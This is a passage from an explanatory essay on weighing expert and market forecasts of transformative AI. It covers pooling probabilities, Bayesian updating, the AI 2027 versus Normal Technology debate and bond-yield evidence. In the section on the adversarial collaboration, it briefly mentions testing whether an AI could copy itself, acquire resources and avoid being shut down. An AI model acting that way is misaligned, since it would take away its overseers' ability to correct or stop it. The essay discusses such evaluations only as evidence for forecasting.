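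Bias reduces how much we can learn from someone's opinion. An executive might predict AGI within five years 90% of the time if it were coming and 60% of the time if it weren't, because the prediction helps him raise money. A listener who thought AGI that soon was 25% likely should raise that estimate only to 33% after hearing him. An expert with nothing at stake might make the same prediction 80% of the time if AGI were coming and 20% of the time if it weren't. Her prediction should raise the listener's estimate from 25% to 57%.

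When readers can check an argument themselves, they can judge it without considering who made it. If free software would raise output by only 1% under certain assumptions, that is true whether a sceptic or an AI company does the calculation. But a biased expert can still leave out whatever weakens their case, so it's worth reading their best opponent as well.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Anthropic's staff warned that their own figures for merged code overstated the productivity gain, and Acemoglu conceded that models had improved faster than he expected. Each of these statements is more informative than another prediction that fits the same source's usual view.

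### Combining probabilities

Suppose three experts give a 60%, a 10% and a 1% chance that AI will transform the economy by 2040. There are several ways to combine their answers. The mean is about 24% and the median is 10%. A third method converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and multiplies them. It then takes the cube root, because there are three experts, and converts the result back:

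$$\sqrt[3]{1.5 \times 0.111 \times 0.0101} \approx 0.119, \qquad \frac{0.119}{1.119} \approx 11\%$$

This is the geometric mean of odds. The next table shows how each method's result changes if the most sceptical expert says 0.01% instead of 1%.

| Method | 60%, 10% and 1% | 60%, 10% and 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24% | 23% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 11% | 2.5% |

The mean makes sense when each expert has a different theory of how the world works and the reader can't tell which is right. If the first expert's theory has a one-in-three chance of being correct, it alone adds 20 percentage points to the combined forecast, however low the other experts' estimates are. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when the experts share a theory but have seen different evidence. One very small probability can lower it sharply, which is useful if the sceptic has good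 reason to be so sure, but a serious weakness if she gave the number little thought. The median is the safest choice for a large survey in which some people have misread the question, but it doesn't reflect how strongly the minority disagrees.

The mean seems best for the dispute between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, because the two sides start from different theories. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing parts of both can produce an inconsistent view, and that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. An average of 24% therefore means a 24% chance of one world and a 76% chance of a very different one, rather than a prediction of moderate change. Averaging dates is a bad idea for the same reason. If one expert expects a transformation in 2030 and another in 2070, the average is 2050, a year that both may consider unlikely.

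All three methods give each expert a separate vote, which is wrong when experts share their sources. Suppose everyone started at 10%, and three experts now say 30%. If they all changed their minds because of the same METR chart, a reader who trusts them should also say 30%. If each had found a separate piece of evidence, the reader should combine all three pieces and say about 86%, because each piece multiplies the odds by 3.86 and all three together multiply them by 57.

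There is a simple formula for how much a crowd is worth when its members tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* experts is as accurate as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth fewer than two, and a hundred are worth hardly more than ten. A statement with 200 signatures may therefore contain only a little more information than one with five. An economist, a hospital manager and a chip engineer who agree are probably more informative than twenty people from the same group chat.

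### Changing one's mind by the right amount

A reader who has settled on a probability needs to know how far new evidence should move it. Take someone who gives a 25% chance to the fast view, that AI will transform society within about ten years, and 75% to the slow view, that this will take several decades. She decides to watch for a clear, lasting acceleration in national productivity by 2028. She thinks the chance of seeing no acceleration is 0.4 if the fast view is right and 0.9 if the slow view is right. (All these numbers are illustrative.) If no acceleration comes, her probability for the fast view should be

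$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.4}{0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.75 \times 0.9} \approx 13\%$$

If she does see an acceleration, the same calculation with 0.6 and 0.1 gives about 67%. Seeing an acceleration changes her estimate much more than not seeing one, because an acceleration is so unlikely if the slow view is right. The next table repeats the calculation for people who start with different probabilities.

| Starting chance of the fast view | After no acceleration | After an acceleration |
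|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 90% |
| 25% | 13% | 67% |
| 10% | 5% | 40% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 6% |

People who start with estimates of 60% and 1% will still disagree sharply in 2028, even if they accept the same facts and reason perfectly. Their disagreement therefore doesn't show that anyone is stubborn or dishonest.

The result also depends on the 0.4, the chance of seeing nothing by 2028 if the fast view is right. Aschenbrenner expects large effects to come late and suddenly, so someone who agrees with him might put that chance at 0.8. An uneventful few years would then lower her confidence in the fast view only from 25% to 23%. But an acceleration would raise it only to 40%, because she gave one just a 0.2 chance of happening by 2028 even if the fast view is right. People who adjust this number after seeing what happens can avoid ever changing their minds, so it's best to write it down beforehand.

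### What opponents agree on

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* shows how much two rival teams can agree on. Both expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Until then, people will probably be able to switch to other tasks when AI takes over one, and industries will hand over work gradually as they come to trust it. Both also accept that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. Neither team would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

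Neither side expected strong AGI before 2029, so both expected much the same world until then. That is why they found no strong near-term disputes at their two-day workshop in 2025. Their predictions differ mainly about what happens once AI automates AI research, when only the *AI 2027* team expects progress to accelerate dramatically.

The two teams also disagree about how long AI's current flaws will last. The *AI 2027* team thinks developers could plausibly fix them within five years and probably will within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to take much longer and think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

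A more demanding experiment was less encouraging. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe by 2100. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all specialists, put the chance at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The groups read each other's arguments and discussed them at length, but neither moved much toward the other.

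The participants then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. The sceptics weren't persuaded by theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would affect their views.

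The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity, such as a large fall in population, and the concerned group gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this finding. Part of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI could do such harm, not whether it ever could. The study was small and about catastrophe, not economic growth, but it gives reason not to expect more discussion to produce agreement.

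Discussion can show onlookers where experts disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs and values. They then compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs about existential risk but only 37% of the pairs about jobs. In most of the pairs about jobs, then, the optimist and the pessimist could both have been right.

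Where guests did contradict each other on these two subjects, they differed mainly over forecasts and causes, and rarely over current facts. For example, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They differ over whether a few people will get most of the gains and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. Evidence could help with both questions. But they also weigh the benefits of change against stability differently, and evidence can't settle that. (Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and people checked the models' work for only thirty of them.)

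### What interest rates can reveal

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so market prices might be a better guide than expert opinion. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates adjusted for inflation. They argue that people who expect to be either far richer or dead in 20 years have little reason to save today. If investors expected either outcome, they would save less and borrow more, and real interest rates would rise.

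Economists write this as the Ramsey rule:

$$r = \rho + m + \gamma g$$

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, *m* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is expected growth in consumption and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and *m* is zero, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. In their original post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

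"Unlikely" can cover a wide range of probabilities, however. Suppose AI might transform the world soon after investors buy a 30-year bond, and that the bond would then be practically worthless to them because they would be either very rich or dead. A 10% chance of this would lower the bond's price by 10%. Spread over 30 years, that adds only about 0.35 percentage points to the annual interest rate. A 25% chance would add about 1 point, and a 50% chance about 2.3. Government borrowing or an ageing population could easily hide a change of 1 point. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't nearly certain of a transformation, but poor evidence against a chance of 10% or even 25%.

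In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also tested the link between growth and interest rates, using inflation-linked bonds from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada and surveys of inflation forecasts covering 89 countries. Higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But no rich country has come close to sustained growth of 30%, so applying the relationship to explosive growth means extrapolating far beyond the data. They consider share prices a worse guide. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and fear of extinction also lowers prices.

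Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) disputes the basic argument that it would, because economic growth can bring better or entirely new goods as well as more of the same ones. If AI will bring a cure for ageing that people can buy in 2045, a dollar saved for 2045 may be worth more than a dollar spent now. People would then save more, and interest rates would fall.

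Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gives a reason for interest rates to rise even earlier than Chow and colleagues suggest. In the model, each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and this prospect alone substantially raises rates in the years before.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) finds that long-term yields on American government bonds, the returns that investors demand for holding them, fell around major AI releases. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI sooner. This is a puzzle for the theory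 because, under the Ramsey rule, yields should have risen if good news about AI raises growth expectations.

Taken literally, the rule implies that the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 points a year, or else lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Neither seems a natural reaction to an impressive new model. Andrews and Farboodi set out some alternatives:

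- AI may enrich people who own shares and make the people who buy safe bonds expect to be poorer.
- The gains may go to wealthy households that save a large part of their income.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

They credit the first of these to a later paper by Maresca, although in Maresca's earlier model expectations of AI raised rates. Because economists can easily explain a move in either direction, we can learn little about what investors believe from a change in rates.

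Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, develop the explanation based on government finances. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending, so lending to the government becomes safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of annual productivity growth would lower yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully took it into account. In an earlier set of 17 releases, ten-year yields fell by 0.09 points per release over fifteen days. That implies a little over 0.01 points of extra growth per release, or about 0.2 points for all 17. So even on this optimistic interpretation, investors were expecting a modest improvement, far from explosive growth.

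Bond yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download and run, according to Andrews and Farboodi's summary of Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). If investors were simply reacting to better AI, yields should have moved the same way around releases of open and closed models. The difference may arise because investors expect freely available models to spread the gains more widely, but nobody has established this. Bond prices suggest that investors pay attention to AI, but they don't yet show when investors expect it to transform society, or even give a clear sign of whether they expect faster growth.

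### Acting before experts agree

Many decisions don't need an exact probability. The pooling method matters only when the threshold for acting falls between the estimates that different methods produce. Suppose a precaution costs $1 and would save $20 if the fast view is right. It is worth taking if that view has more than a 5% chance of being right, so all three estimates from the pooling example (10%, 11% and 24%) justify it. If the precaution would save only $5, the threshold is 20%, and only the mean, 24%, justifies it. If it would save $3, the threshold is about 33%, and none of the estimates does.

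Some policies make sense whichever side is right. *Common Ground*, written by both teams, calls for outside audits of advanced AI systems, legal protection for whistleblowers, and government staff who understand the technology. Audits would catch faulty products if change is slow and dangerous ones if it is fast. The paper also says that nobody should put today's AI in control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that AI companies shouldn't be able to automate their own research in secret, although only one team expects such automation to produce an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this sort of agreement more important than agreement about the future, but they warn that even the easier measures will be hard to carry out.

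The teams disagree about how much depends on alignment, which means training AI systems to act as people intend. Both want more research on it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI under control by other means, and that doing so doesn't look particularly hard. The *AI 2027* team expects those other means to fail once AI is far more capable than people. A government that relied on those means would therefore be betting on the slow view. If it instead stopped AI development until researchers had solved alignment, it would be betting on the fast view, and would give up years of benefits if that view was wrong.

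Some people argue for always planning around the earliest dates, because being unprepared for AGI would be worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues accept part of this but point out that the same argument could justify almost any precaution. Rules written for a danger that never comes can protect large companies from smaller competitors and discourage useful research, and nobody can measure how many inventions are lost as a result.

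Governments could time each policy to the stage of AI development or adoption that causes the problem. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, so safety tests have to come before release, and governments should plan them around the earlier forecasts. Help for displaced workers can wait until jobs are lost, but the system for delivering it has to be ready by then, and expanding unemployment insurance or setting up retraining takes years of legislation and administration. A government could pass the law and build the payment system now, then start the extra payments only if unemployment among office workers rises past a set level. If the slower forecasts are right, it will have spent a little on software and paperwork it didn't need yet.

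Individuals can also choose actions that make sense whether AI transforms society quickly or slowly, such as learning to use AI tools and keeping several months' wages in savings. Emptying a pension because AGI might arrive by 2030 would be ruinous if change is slow and might not help much if it is fast.
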